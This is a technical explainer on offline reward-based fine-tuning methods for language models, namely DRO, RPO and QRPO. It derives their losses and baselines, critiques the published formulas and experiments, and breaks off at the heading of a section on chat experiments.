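DRO never calculates the partition function Z(x), relying instead on the constraint that a policy's probabilities sum to one. The loss cannot be negative, and it is zero when the optimal policy is paired with the true baseline. Richemond and colleagues prove that no other pair reaches zero, provided that the data distribution μ and the reference policy can produce the same responses.

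The proof is short. Suppose some policy and some baseline V reach zero loss. Then every response that can appear in the data must have the probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( (r(x,y) − V(x)) / β )

If the data can contain any response the reference policy might write, these probabilities must add up to one. They do so only when V(x) = β · log Z(x), and the policy is then optimal.

The argument fails without that coverage. Suppose the data for the easy prompt contain only good answers, all with a reward of 1. The formula then gives good answers a total probability of 0.5 · e^(1−V), and the data don't constrain the probability of bad answers. A baseline of 0.620 gives good answers the correct 73%, but a baseline of 1 gives them 50% and a baseline of 3 gives them 7%, and all three baselines have zero loss. Including some bad answers in the data would rule out the wrong baselines.

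Two ordinary language models satisfy the condition in theory, since each gives every possible response a nonzero probability, but a finite dataset never does. In the extreme case of one response per prompt, a large enough value network could memorise every rating and set V(x) equal to r, making the loss zero with the policy unchanged. DRO avoids this only if the value network generalises, giving similar baselines to similar prompts. Whether it does is the main thing to know about DRO on real single-trajectory data, and the theorem does not cover it.

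### One training step

Write u for the residual, r − V − β · ρ. Differentiating the loss gives

−u · ∇V(x)  for the value network

−β · u · ∇log π(y|x)  for the policy

Training moves each network against its gradient, so a positive residual raises both V(x) and the probability of the response. Both networks are being fitted to the same reward, but V(x) applies to every response to a prompt. Suppose the easy prompt appears once with a thumbs-up and once with a thumbs-down, V(x) is 0.5, and the policy still equals the reference policy. The residuals are +0.5 and −0.5. Their effects on V(x) cancel, but training still makes the first response more probable and the second less.

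At the start of training, the best-fitting baseline is the average reward of the logged responses. If the reference policy generated them, this average is 0.5 on the easy prompt and 0.05 on the hard one. With a value network that has learned these averages, a thumbs-down counts ten times as much on the easy prompt as on the hard one, whereas KTO initially gives both the same weight. As the policy improves, the baselines rise towards their final values of 0.620 and 0.082.

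Expanding the policy's gradient shows two familiar parts:

−β · [ (r − V) · ∇log π(y|x) − (β/2) · ∇ρ(x,y)² ]

The first part is the update of a standard policy-gradient algorithm, which makes a response more probable in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the baseline. The second penalises the squared log-ratio and takes the place of the KL penalty. Richemond and colleagues divide the whole expression by β, which worked better in their experiments, probably because the policy and the value network otherwise learn at very different speeds. This leaves

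−(r − V) · ∇log π(y|x) + (β/2) · ∇ρ(x,y)²

The algorithm printed in the paper omits the β in the last term. This makes no difference at the default β = 1, but at any other value, a developer who copied the printed version would train the policy towards a log-ratio of r − V instead of (r − V)/β.

With this rescaling and a separate value network, the method is called DRO-V. One step goes as follows:

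1. Draw a batch of triplets from the dataset (32 in the experiments).
2. Compute each response's log-probability under the policy and under the frozen reference policy, and subtract to get the log-ratio.
3. Run the value network on each prompt to get V(x).
4. Subtract V(x) and β times the log-ratio from the reward to get the residual.
5. Update both networks with their gradients, averaged over the batch.

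The procedure needs no new responses or reward model, but it needs a value network in memory alongside the policy and the reference policy.

### Why a wrong baseline biases offline training

Reinforcement learning textbooks usually present a baseline as a way to reduce noise. Subtracting a constant c from every reward on a prompt changes the average policy update by c times the average of ∇log π(y|x). If the responses were sampled from the current policy, that average is zero, because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one and can't all rise at once.

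If another model wrote the responses, the average is generally not zero. It points in the same direction as supervised fine-tuning, which makes every logged response more probable. A baseline that is too low therefore also trains the policy to imitate the responses, whatever their quality, and one that is too high trains it to avoid them.

The easy prompt shows how large the effect can be. The reference policy gives good answers half the time, and with β = 1 the optimal policy gives them 73% of the time. The table shows the policy that minimises the DRO loss when V(x) is fixed at a given value, for three datasets that differ only in how many of the logged answers are good.

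| Fixed baseline | 10% of data good | 50% of data good | 90% of data good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (too low) | 54% | 66% | 82% |
| 0.620 (correct) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 (too high) | 81% | 79% | 57% |

With the correct baseline, the quality of the logged answers does not affect the result. With a baseline of 0, the policy moves towards the logged answers, whether they are good or bad. With a baseline of 1, good data make the policy worse, because it learns to avoid the answers it sees most often.

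Richemond and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let V̂ be the wrong baseline, π̂ the policy that results from training against it, and V_fit the baseline that would fit π̂ best, which is the average of r − β · ρ over the logged responses. Then for every response

| log( π̂(y|x) / π⋆(y|x) ) | ≤ (2/β) · max_y | ( V_fit(x) − V̂(x) ) · ( 1 − π̂(y|x)/μ(y|x) ) |

The right-hand side multiplies the error in the baseline by the mismatch between the trained policy and the data. If either factor is zero, the policy is optimal. In the table's first row, where half the data is good, the bound is 0.35 and the largest actual error in log-probability is 0.24, so the bound is reasonably tight there.

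The bound implies that mistakes in V(x) matter more when the penalty is weak, because the same product allows ten times the error at β = 0.1 as at β = 1. It also implies that old logs are riskier than recent ones. If the new policy often writes a response that the old model almost never wrote, the ratio π̂/μ is very large and V(x) has to be very accurate.

The penalty also behaves differently offline, because its average gradient matches that of the KL penalty only when the responses come from the current policy. With logged data, it directly restrains the policy only on the logged responses.

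### Experiments against KTO

Richemond and colleagues turned UltraFeedback into triplets and rescaled the rewards to mean 0 and variance 1. They trained two instruction-tuned T5 models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. T5 is an older Google family with an encoder that processes the prompt and a decoder that generates the response, whereas most chatbots use only a decoder. They used PaLM 2, another Google model, to compare pairs of responses on helpfulness and how well they fulfilled the instruction.

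KTO needs a binary label, so Richemond and colleagues counted a response as a thumbs-up if its reward was above the average of its batch. They tried three values of β for KTO and kept the best, but used the default β = 1 for DRO-V. For each method, they saved the model every 2,000 steps and chose the version with the highest win rate over the starting model. The results below are the averages they report over five sets of 1,000 test prompts, with standard deviations of at most 1 point.

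| Win rate | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-V over the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO over the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO-V over KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

DRO-V beat KTO 63.4% to 36.6% on the smaller model and 57.5% to 42.5% on the larger one. When each method was compared with the starting model instead, DRO-V's lead over KTO shrank from 11.4 points on the smaller model to 3.3 on the larger. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect a large advantage on much larger models. The standard deviations reflect the choice of test prompts but not chance differences between training runs.

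Converting the scores to thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels for KTO favours DRO-V. KTO gets the same thumbs-up for a slightly above-average response and an excellent one, while DRO-V trains on the full score. The experiment therefore shows that DRO-V with graded rewards outperforms KTO with a binary version of them. Training DRO-V on the same binary labels would have been easy, and would have given the comparison that a developer with only such labels needs.

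Length may also have helped DRO-V. The paper prints eight prompts with a response from each method, and DRO-V's response is longer in all eight. When asked to label a book review as good or bad, the KTO model answered "Good Review", while the DRO-V model wrote a paragraph about the reviewer's mixed feelings without choosing a label. Richemond and colleagues think that PaLM 2 often rewarded a combination of helpfulness and concision. But eight examples are a small selection, and the win rates are not corrected for length.

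### How much the separate baselines contributed

The remaining experiments used the smaller model. Both methods were sensitive to β:

| Win rate over the starting model | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO-V | 70.5% | 78.9% | 76.6% |
| KTO | 63.5% | 61.9% | 67.5% |

KTO's best result came at the highest β tried, so a wider search might have found a better result. That value, β = 5, is also odd because it is fifty times the usual 0.1. It makes KTO's curve almost flat for any response whose log-ratio is more than 1 away from the reference point, so most examples would soon have little effect. The search covered only β, and another setting, such as the learning rate, may not have suited KTO.

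DRO-V was robust to changes in the learning rate. When both networks used the same rate, its win rate stayed between 78.4% and 78.9% for learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ and fell to 73.7% at 10⁻⁵. Raising only the value network's rate increased the win rate slightly at each step, from 76.8% at the lowest rate to 79.1% at the highest. This would be expected if the policy learns better from a baseline that has already settled.

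The most informative test varied the value network itself. These models trained for only 10,000 steps, a quarter of the usual number.

| Win rate over the starting model | One value per batch | Separate values |
|---|---|---|
| Separate value network | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| Value taken from the policy network | 57.6% | 55.5% |

Using one network for both the model and the baseline cut the win rate from 76.6% to 55.5%, not much better than the starting model. With two networks, learning a separate value for each prompt raised the win rate by 4.5 points over using a single value for the whole batch, and won 54.9% of direct comparisons. The learned baseline therefore helps, but it cannot fully explain DRO-V's lead over KTO. Even with a single value per batch and a quarter of the training, DRO-V had a higher win rate than KTO's best (72.1% against 67.5%). The graded rewards and the squared loss are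 the most likely explanations for the rest of the lead.

The triplets also kept UltraFeedback's several responses to each prompt, so the value network could learn a prompt's baseline from several ratings. Live users giving a thumbs up or down would seldom rate several responses to the same prompt.

Richemond and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few tasks and only small models. They did not compare DRO-V with DPO or any other pairwise method, although they could have taken the pairs from UltraFeedback. The paper does not link to any code.

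### Mathematics with 7-billion-parameter models

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, made the missing comparison with a pairwise method, DPO. They sampled 20 solutions to each training problem from the model they were about to train and marched each one as right or wrong. They used all the solutions for KTO and DRO, and pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same problem for DPO. They also tested rejection sampling, a simpler method that fine-tunes the model on only the correct solutions. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, when the model always picks its most probable next token. The last model in the table, based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had learned to write long chains of reasoning.

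| Model and test | Start | Rejection sampling | DPO | KTO | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B, GSM8K | 39.7 | 53.6 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 62.9 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, MATH | 17.0 | 21.7 | 23.2 | 18.6 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2 7B, GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2 7B, MATH | 53.7 | 57.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5 with long reasoning, GSM8K | 76.6 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5 with long reasoning, MATH | 58.6 | 71.4 | 68.2 | 61.3 | 66.9 |

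DRO performed about as well as DPO, ahead in two rows and behind in four, mostly by small margins. That is a good result for a method that doesn't need pairs. DRO beat KTO in five rows, but KTO's learning rate may have been too low. Ji and colleagues trained KTO at the rates they had chosen for DPO, 5 × 10⁻⁸ for Gemma and 10⁻⁷ for the others, which are far below what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend. They searched separately for DRO's rates, which ended up two to five times as high as KTO's.

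The data suited DRO unusually well. The reference policy had generated every solution, so the data matched that policy, and 20 marked solutions per problem gave the value network a direct estimate of how hard each problem was. The best β was 0.03, far below the 1.0 that worked for T5, so DRO's default β does not carry over to other models and rewards. On eight A100 processors, training Gemma or Qwen2 took about six hours with DRO and four with DPO or KTO.

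On the model with long reasoning, DRO trailed even rejection sampling, by 4.5 points on MATH. Ji and colleagues argue that DRO handles long solutions badly because it treats the whole response as a single action. A solution with nine correct steps and one mistake gets a reward of 0, and the update lowers the probability of all ten steps. Their method, Direct Q-Function Optimization, applies the same kind of loss at every token, with a value for each partly written solution. Its loss reduces to DRO's if the whole response counts as a single action. The method scored higher than DRO in every row of the table, by 0.3 to 7.3 points. In one example from GSM8K, the predicted value fell from 0.67 to 0.10 after a wrong equation appeared in the solution.

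This method also reweights the logged solutions according to how probable they are under the current policy. Removing that weight from the policy's loss lowered Gemma's GSM8K score by at least 3.8 points. The weights determine which errors count most in the loss. In theory this should not matter, because the optimal policy and baseline have a residual of zero on every response, but a trained model never reaches that optimum.

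In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024) independently developed a similar method and released their code. They trace the idea to Path Consistency Learning, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% on MATH, compared with 49.2% for DPO and 48.3% for KTO. A version that applied the loss only to whole responses, which is close to DRO, did worse than the token-level version. After training, using the value network to choose among partial solutions improved accuracy on a subset of MATH by up to 17.9% in relative terms.

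Both studies used automatically marked solutions with several attempts per problem. They show that DRO's loss works on larger, decoder-only models, but they leave open whether the value network can learn a useful baseline from one user's rating of one response.

### Doing without the second network

Richemond and colleagues also looked for a version that trains only the policy. For a fixed policy, the best V(x) is the average of r − β · ρ over the responses to a prompt. Putting that average into the loss leaves the variance of r − β · ρ across those responses, which a single response can't supply. With two responses, the variance is proportional to

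( r(x,y₂) − r(x,y₁) − β · ρ(x,y₂) + β · ρ(x,y₁) )²

This is the pairwise loss that Whitfill and Slocum used, but with a difference in rewards in place of a price. To use only one response per prompt, the policy-only version, DRO-P, takes the variance over a batch of different prompts, which amounts to giving them all the same baseline. DRO-P improved on the starting model but did worse than DRO-V.

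Several later methods keep DRO's identity but obtain the baseline differently. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) trains on both fresh and stored responses, using the fact that the same optimality condition must hold for any response the model could write. A*-PO estimates the value function before training the policy, according to the survey *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025).

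*ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025), which Richemond co-wrote, takes the values from the language model's own outputs, the arrangement that failed in DRO's experiments. Its analysis suggests that this failed because the reference model's raw outputs are a poor first guess at the values. A naive loss is then above zero even when every reward is zero, so training starts to change the model when there is nothing to learn. *ShiQ* removes this unwanted update by measuring values relative to the reference model's outputs. Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025) consider joint training of the two networks unstable, and in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* they calculate the baseline directly from the rewards in the dataset.

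## Reward Partitioning Optimization: estimating the baseline from the dataset

Faye and colleagues object to DRO's value network because it is a second network to store, train and tune. They also object that it learns at the same time as the policy, so an error in one disturbs the other, and that it learns from responses other models wrote, so its mistakes can bias the policy. Richemond and colleagues themselves showed that the last objection is well founded. The evidence for instability is weaker, since DRO-V's win rate barely changed when they changed the learning rate of both networks tenfold.

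Reward Partitioning Optimization (RPO) drops the value network and calculates each prompt's baseline from the rewards in the dataset. Like DRO, it accepts any scalar reward.

Other methods are also abbreviated as RPO. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the abbreviation for a mathematical framework that covers DPO, SimPO and several other methods. It also stands for Regularized Preference Optimization, a 2024 method. *GroupDPO* (2026) explains that this method adds to DPO a supervised loss on the preferred response. "DRO" is ambiguous too, and Faye and colleagues once expand it as "distributionally robust optimization", a different technique.

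### A sum over the logged responses

RPO first groups the dataset by prompt. Suppose a prompt has k logged responses, y₁ to y_k, with rewards r₁ to r_k. The estimates of the partition function and the baseline are

Ẑ(x) = Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x) · exp(r_j/β),  V̂(x) = β · log Ẑ(x)

This is the definition of Z(x), except that the sum covers only the responses in the dataset instead of every possible response. The policy then minimises the average of

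½ · ( ρ(x,y_i) − (r_i − V̂(x))/β )²

where ρ is the log-ratio. The loss is DRO's divided by β², with a fixed number in place of the value network's prediction. V̂(x) depends only on the data and the frozen reference policy, so a developer could calculate it once before training, although the printed algorithm recalculates it for every batch.

The estimate is exact when the dataset contains every answer the reference policy could give. Suppose the easy prompt from the earlier example is a yes-or-no question, the reference policy gives each answer half the time, and the dataset contains both. With β = 1, the sum is 0.5 × 2.718 + 0.5 × 1, or 1.859, which is the true Z(x). For open-ended text, however, the logged responses are a tiny fraction of what the reference policy might write, so the sum omits nearly all the terms in Z(x).

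### One response per prompt

With a single logged response, the sum has one term, and the estimated baseline is

V̂(x) = r + β · log π_ref(y|x)

Subtracting this from the reward leaves −β · log π_ref(y|x), so the target log-ratio is −log π_ref(y|x). The reward has cancelled. Putting the target into the loss gives

½ · ( log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) + log π_ref(y|x) )² = ½ · ( log π(y|x) )²

The reference policy also cancels. The loss reaches zero only when the policy gives the logged response a probability of 1, whatever that response's reward. So when each prompt has one response, RPO as printed imitates good and bad responses alike.

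Supervised fine-tuning minimises −log π(y|x). The RPO gradient points in the same direction but is larger by a factor of −log π(y|x), so a response with a log-probability of −200 gets four times the extra weight of one at −50. Training therefore pushes the policy hardest to copy the responses it assigns the lowest probability, which will include some of the worst responses in the data.

### Several responses per prompt

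With k different responses, the rewards no longer cancel. The target probability of response i is

π_ref(y_i|x) · exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x) · exp(r_j/β)

These targets add up to 1 over the k logged responses, so no probability is left for any other response. The correct targets would put most of the probability on responses outside the dataset.

To see how this affects the rewards, suppose β = 1 and there are two responses of a few dozen words each, one good and one poor. The reference policy assigns a somewhat higher probability to the poor response.

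| | Good response | Poor response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | −1 |
| Log-probability under the reference policy | −60 | −50 |
| Estimated baseline V̂(x) | −51.0 | −51.0 |
| Target log-ratio | +52.0 | +50.0 |
| Target probability | 0.03% | 99.97% |

The true baseline can't be close to −51. Z(x) is an average of exp(r/β), so V(x) must lie between the lowest and highest rewards that a response to the prompt could receive. An estimate far below that range places both responses far above the baseline, so training raises both. The rewards affect only the difference of 2 between two increases of 50 or more. The target distribution still favours the poor response, because its higher probability under the reference policy outweighs the reward.

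### Other ways to normalise

If the reference policy generated the logged responses, a plain average of exp(r_j/β) would be a reasonable estimate of Z(x), because more probable responses already appear more often in the sample. Multiplying each term by π_ref counts their probability twice. In the example, the plain average gives a baseline of 0.43 and targets of +0.57 for the good response and −1.43 for the poor one. When β is small, though, a handful of samples is far too few for this average to be accurate.

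Using an average also fails when there is only one response per prompt. The baseline then equals the reward, so the target log-ratio is zero and the policy learns nothing, whereas without averaging it learns to imitate the response.

Working code probably differs from the printed formula. Single-precision arithmetic rounds a probability to zero once its logarithm falls below about −104, which is common for a response of a few paragraphs, and the logarithm of the sum then fails. Adding the terms in logarithmic form avoids the problem without changing the result. Averaging log-probabilities per token, as SimPO does, would change the result and bring the baseline back to a sensible size, but the reward would still cancel when there is only one response. A later version of the paper prints the same estimator and no longer links to the code, so the experimental results are the best clue to what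 Faye and colleagues ran.

Their later version lists the need for several responses per prompt as a limitation, although its abstract still presents RPO as a method for single-trajectory data. This requirement rules out most thumbs-up and thumbs-down logs. It also removes much of the reason to avoid pairwise methods, because any prompt with two differently scored responses supplies a pair for DPO. A developer who wants to keep the size of the scores can use the squared pairwise loss that Richemond and colleagues derived, which needs no baseline.

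### Experiments with Flan-T5

Faye and colleagues trained three sizes of Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5, on UltraFeedback, with rewards rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. They used β = 1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ throughout. They tested on 1,000 UltraFeedback examples whose response had the top score of 10. Two open models, one from the Mistral family and one from the LLaMA family, judged RPO's responses against those of KTO, DRO and a supervised fine-tuned baseline, with the option of answering "Neutral".

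| Model size | Judge | RPO over supervised baseline | RPO over KTO | RPO over DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 million | Mistral | 82.8% | 82.6% | 84.0% |
| 77 million | LLaMA | 63.7% | 65.8% | 65.3% |
| 783 million | Mistral | 84.2% | 86.5% | 84.9% |
| 783 million | LLaMA | 73.0% | 72.3% | 74.8% |
| 2.85 billion | Mistral | 83.0% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 2.85 billion | LLaMA | 68.4% | 61.2% | 67.2% |

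RPO won every comparison, but the two judges' estimates of the margin differ by at least 10 points. On the largest model, they put RPO's win rate over KTO at 93.6% and 61.2%. Those two figures have the largest standard deviations in the table, 5.9 and 9.3 points, while most of the others are below 2.5. Part of the gap between judges may come from how readily each one answers "Neutral". Faye and colleagues call the Mistral judge more discriminating, but a judge strongly biased toward a surface feature such as length would also produce lopsided results.

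More strangely, RPO's lead over DRO in the table is about the same as its lead over the supervised baseline. If DRO had improved on that baseline, RPO's lead over DRO should have been smaller, but in five of the six rows it was slightly larger. Yet when Richemond and colleagues trained T5 models of nearly the same sizes, DRO-V easily beat its starting model. Either the supervised baseline here was much stronger than their starting model, or DRO trained badly here.

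KTO seems to have trained badly too, at least on the largest model. BERTScore, which uses a language model's internal representations to measure how similar two texts are, fell from 0.850 for the smallest KTO model to 0.788 for the largest. The learning rate was twenty times what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO, though they did not work with T5. Richemond and colleagues also got their best KTO result on T5 with β = 5, not β = 1.

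RPO had the best BERTScore at every size (0.870 on the largest model, against 0.854 for DRO). It also had the best ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, and the lowest toxicity. BERTScore and ROUGE-L are weak evidence of better alignment here because they compare a model's output with the top-scoring UltraFeedback response to the same prompt. A method that imitates UltraFeedback responses will do well on them whether or not it uses the rewards. The test set adds further bias because it excludes every prompt that none of the four sampled models answered perfectly.

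RPO took the fewest hours to train at all three sizes. This is unsurprising, since it doesn't use a second network, as DRO does, or process mismatched pairs, as KTO does.

Neither version of the paper compares RPO with DPO. Since RPO needs several responses per prompt anyway, this was the comparison that mattered most.

### Training without the baseline

Faye and colleagues also trained RPO without V̂(x), so that the target log-ratio was simply r/β. In the first version of the experiment, this made the models much worse. For the largest model, BERTScore fell from 0.870 to 0.771 and ROUGE-L from 0.297 to 0.207. The judges preferred full RPO in over 90% of comparisons at every model size and every β.

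A collapse on this scale is hard to explain. After rescaling, the average reward is zero, so without a baseline, above-average responses should become more probable and below-average ones less. Omitting the baseline is the same as setting it to zero for every prompt, and using one shared baseline lowered DRO-V's performance by only a few points. Zero is also a reasonable guess, since the correct baseline at β = 1 is 0.5 for rewards that follow a standard normal distribution.

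The later version repeats the test and reports a much smaller effect. On the largest Flan-T5, BERTScore without the baseline is 0.846 instead of 0.771, while full RPO's score is unchanged.

### Larger models and fewer responses

The later version adds three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and uses GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 as judges. It also varies how many responses per prompt remain in the training data and adds random noise to the rewards. The table gives RPO's win rates over the supervised baseline with GPT-4o as judge.

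| Model | Full RPO | 75% of responses | 25% of responses | No baseline | Slight noise (σ = 0.1) | Heavy noise (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 77 million | 81.4 | 83.8 | 77.9 | 76.9 | 83.9 | 77.2 |
| Flan-T5, 783 million | 85.8 | 86.9 | 82.0 | 83.9 | 87.0 | 80.4 |
| Flan-T5, 2.85 billion | 86.2 | 89.3 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 82.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 89.0 | 85.1 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 83.4 |
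| LLaMA-3-8B | 89.1 | 89.5 | 85.4 | 87.0 | 89.6 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4 | 89.8 | 85.8 | 87.3 | 89.9 | 84.0 |

Faye and colleagues conclude that every reduction in the number of responses makes the results worse. That holds for the similarity scores but not for these win rates. All six models did better with a quarter of the responses removed, and also with slight noise in the rewards. Claude 3.5 gave the same pattern. Neither change should help, so differences of up to 3 points here are probably chance, or the full-RPO figures come from a different setup. Removing the baseline lowered the win rates of five of the six models by only 1 to 2 points, which is within that range.

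UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, so the 25% column shows training on one response per prompt, the case in which the reward cancels. These models still beat the supervised baseline 78% to 86% of the time, only 3 to 4 points below full RPO, and some of that loss must come from training on less data. With a plain average instead of the printed sum, the policy would not have moved from the reference policy. The win rate would then have been close to 50%, assuming the supervised baseline was also the reference policy, as is usual. The result fits the printed formula much better and suggests that imitating UltraFeedback's responses produced most of RPO's gains.

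The other tests also suggest that RPO makes little use of its rewards. Adding noise with σ = 1 to the rewards lowered the win rates by only 4 to 5 points, although the noise was as large as the signal if Faye and colleagues added it after rescaling. They attribute this robustness to the normalisation, but a method that largely ignores its rewards would be just as robust. Raising β from 1 to 5, which divides the influence of the rewards by five, left the win rates of the five larger models the same or slightly higher.

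Training with the rewards shuffled at random among the responses to each prompt would easily show whether the model learns from the scores or by imitation. Shuffling should make the model much worse if it learns from the scores, but should hardly change it otherwise.

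## Quantile Reward Policy Optimization: changing the reward so the baseline is known

DRO and RPO keep the original rewards and estimate the baseline V(x) that goes with them. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), which Matrenok and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, replaces each reward with one whose baseline can be calculated from a formula. The loss is otherwise the same squared error as DRO's, but it doesn't need a value network. However, the developer needs a way to score new responses, and the policy trains towards a slightly different goal.

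### The baseline depends only on the spread of rewards

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so it seems to require the probability of each one. Matrenok and colleagues simplify it by grouping responses with the same reward. Every response with reward r contributes the same factor, exp(r/β), and the probabilities in the group add up to the chance that the reference policy earns r. The sum becomes

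Z(x) = E[ exp(r/β) ]

where the average is over the rewards of the reference policy's own responses. If the reference policy earns the same spread of rewards on two prompts, they have the same baseline, whatever the responses contain.

The obvious next step is to sample some responses and average. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, the baseline estimated from n samples has a standard error of about

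β · √( ( exp(σ²/β²) − 1 ) / n )

The formula holds only when n is well above exp(σ²/β²), which is therefore a rough minimum for a usable estimate. With σ = 1, it grows very quickly as β falls:

| β | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples needed per prompt | 3 | 55 | 67,000 | 72 billion | 3 × 10^43 |

The last figure is e^100, which Matrenok and colleagues round to the 10^40 mentioned earlier. Sampling works for β = 1, which suited DRO on T5, but not for the values of 0.1 and below that are common in preference training.

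With too few samples, the estimate is usually too low. Among ten responses, the best reward is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which at β = 0.1 gives an estimated baseline of roughly 1.3, while the true baseline is 5. Training would therefore raise the probability of any response with a reward of 2, even though the optimal policy would lower it.

### From rewards to quantiles

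If the distribution of rewards were known, Z(x) could be calculated without sampling. Assuming a distribution is risky because real rewards may not follow it, so QRPO converts the rewards to a distribution that is known in advance. The new reward is the response's quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher:

R_q(x,y) = Pr[ r(x,y′) ≤ r(x,y) ],  with y′ drawn from π_ref

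A response that beats 90% of what the reference policy writes gets 0.9. If ties are rare, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are uniform between 0 and 1, since by definition a tenth of them fall in the bottom tenth, and so on. The average of exp(r/β) is then a simple integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β · ( exp(1/β) − 1 )

This value is the same for every prompt. At β = 0.1 it is about 2,202, which gives a baseline of 0.770. The optimal policy then changes each response's probability as follows.

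| Quantile | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in probability | 2,200 times less | 180 times less | 15 times less | None | 3.7 times more | 10 times more |

KTO and BCO also use one reference point for many prompts, but theirs is a compromise between easy and hard prompts. QRPO can share a baseline across prompts because the quantile already accounts for difficulty. A mediocre solution to a hard problem gets a high quantile if the reference policy usually does worse.

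Converting rewards to quantiles discards the size of the differences between them. Suppose the scores on one prompt range from 0.90 to 0.91 and those on another from 0.1 to 0.9. The best response gets a quantile of 1 on both prompts and the worst gets a quantile near 0, so training treats a gap of 0.01 and a gap of 0.8 alike. QRPO therefore uses only the order of the scores for each prompt, although Matrenok and colleagues present it as a way to use absolute rewards. Like a pairwise method, it is unaffected if a rater marks every response to a prompt two points lower. It also can't measure how much more a better response matters on one prompt than on another, which is the information Whitfill and Slocum found missing from ordinal data.

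A developer can reshape the quantiles with any increasing function f, provided the integral of exp(f(t)/β) from 0 to 1 is finite. For example, f can give them a normal distribution, but this doesn't restore the original gaps between rewards on each prompt.

### The link to picking the best of N

A common way to improve a model's output without training is to sample N responses, score them and keep the best. The chance that all N fall below quantile t is t^N, so the quantile of the best one has density N · t^(N−1).

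QRPO's optimal policy is close to best-of-N sampling from the reference policy. If the reward were the logarithm of a response's quantile t, the optimal policy would multiply the response's reference probability by an amount proportional to exp(log t / β), or t^(1/β), which gives exactly the best-of-N distribution with N = 1/β + 1. QRPO uses the quantile itself, but when β is small, only quantiles near 1 matter, and there log t is almost equal to t − 1. At β = 0.1, 63% of the optimal policy's responses would rank in the reference policy's top tenth, compared with 69% for the best of 11 samples. A model that reached this optimum would therefore need only one sample to give similar quality to the best of 11.

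| β | Baseline | Share of the reference policy's responses to make more probable | Equivalent N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.770 | 23% | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.954 | 4.6% | 101 |
| 0.001 | 0.993 | 0.7% | 1,001 |
| 0.0003 | 0.998 | 0.2% | 3,334 |

Matrenok and colleagues prove that a broad family of transformations leads to nearly the same optimal policy when β is small. But training rarely reaches the optimum, and in their preliminary experiments the logarithm did slightly worse than the plain quantile. On their project page, they call a full comparison of the transformations an open question.

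### Scoring reference responses in advance

Before training, QRPO samples n responses from the reference policy for each prompt and scores them with the same reward model or program that scored the training responses. The estimated quantile of a training response is the share of these n scores that are no higher than its own. Training then minimises the average of

( R_q(x,y) − β · log Z − β · ρ(x,y) )²

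where ρ is the log-ratio. The sampled responses can double as training data, so the extra work need not go to waste.

Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt, so their quantile estimates are rough. For a response whose true quantile is 0.9, ten references give a standard error of 0.095, and dividing by β = 0.1 gives an error of nearly 1 in the target log-ratio. But the estimated quantile is correct on average, and the size of each update is proportional to the residual, so errors on different prompts tend to cancel. This doesn't happen with a sampled Z(x), because small samples nearly always miss the rare high rewards, which makes the baseline too low.

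With one reference response, the quantile is 1 if the training response scores at least as high as the reference and 0 otherwise, so the label is only a comparison of two responses to the same prompt.

A log of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is not enough for QRPO, because no user has rated the reference responses. The developer would first have to train a reward model on those ratings, and that model would have its own problems with uneven topics and harsh raters. The developer could then generate and score any number of responses to each prompt, so the data would no longer be single-trajectory in the strict sense, although each update still uses one response.

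Even if users could rate the reference responses, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings would work poorly because many responses would tie. On the hard prompt from the earlier example, the reference policy gives good answers 5% of the time. A bad answer scores as high as the 95% of reference responses that are also bad, so its quantile is 0.95. With β = 0.1 and the baseline of 0.770, the training target would make that bad answer six times *more* probable.

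Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate formula that estimates how often each reward value occurs, for use when there are fewer than about ten possible values. This corrects the baseline to 0.953 on the hard prompt, but the rewards for good and bad answers still differ by only 0.05, so the share of good answers rises only from 5% to 8%. With the original rewards of 1 and 0, it would rise to 99.9%. Converting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to quantiles is also unnecessary, since a few dozen rated samples would give a usable estimate of the success rate and hence of Z(x). Matrenok and colleagues did not test binary rewards.

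### Chat experiments against DPO, SimPO and REBEL

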